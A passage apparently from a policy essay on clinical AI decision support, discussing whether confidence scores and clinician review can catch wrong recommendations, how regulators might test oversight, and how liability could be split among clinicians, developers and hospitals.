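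The reply is right that someone or something has to decide which cases go to a clinician. But the confidence signal could select the wrong cases, since even well-calibrated confidence may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as MedGemma's results showed. It is therefore probably better to limit the drugs and patients first and use confidence as an additional safeguard. Trials are needed to show whether either safeguard prevents harm, because the survey can show only what clinicians want.

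### Whether the law can rely on human review

The FDA's fourth condition, the AI Act's duty of oversight and malpractice law all depend on clinicians being able to recognise bad advice. The evidence supports this assumption only for some outputs. Radiologists reading mammograms and junior clinicians reading LLM answers missed many errors they could have found, so giving clinicians time and information is not enough to show that their review works. However, physicians who reviewed AMIE's cases consistently corrected invented facts, which they could check against the conversation.

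Regulators could ask developers for direct evidence that their software meets the fourth condition. The FDA already notes that developers may sometimes need usability tests to establish this. Such a test could give clinicians a realistic mix of right and wrong recommendations and measure how many of each they reject. If clinicians accepted most of the wrong ones, the software would need FDA oversight no matter how much information it displayed.

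Liability could be divided according to what each party is able to check. A clinician can reasonably be held responsible for using a risk score on the wrong kind of patient, overlooking a mistyped age, or ignoring symptoms that contradict the score. The developer and the hospital are better placed to answer for the score's accuracy, since only they can test it on enough patients. A hospital that makes clinicians sign off on scores nobody could check at the bedside can blame them for errors, but it does very little to make patients safer.
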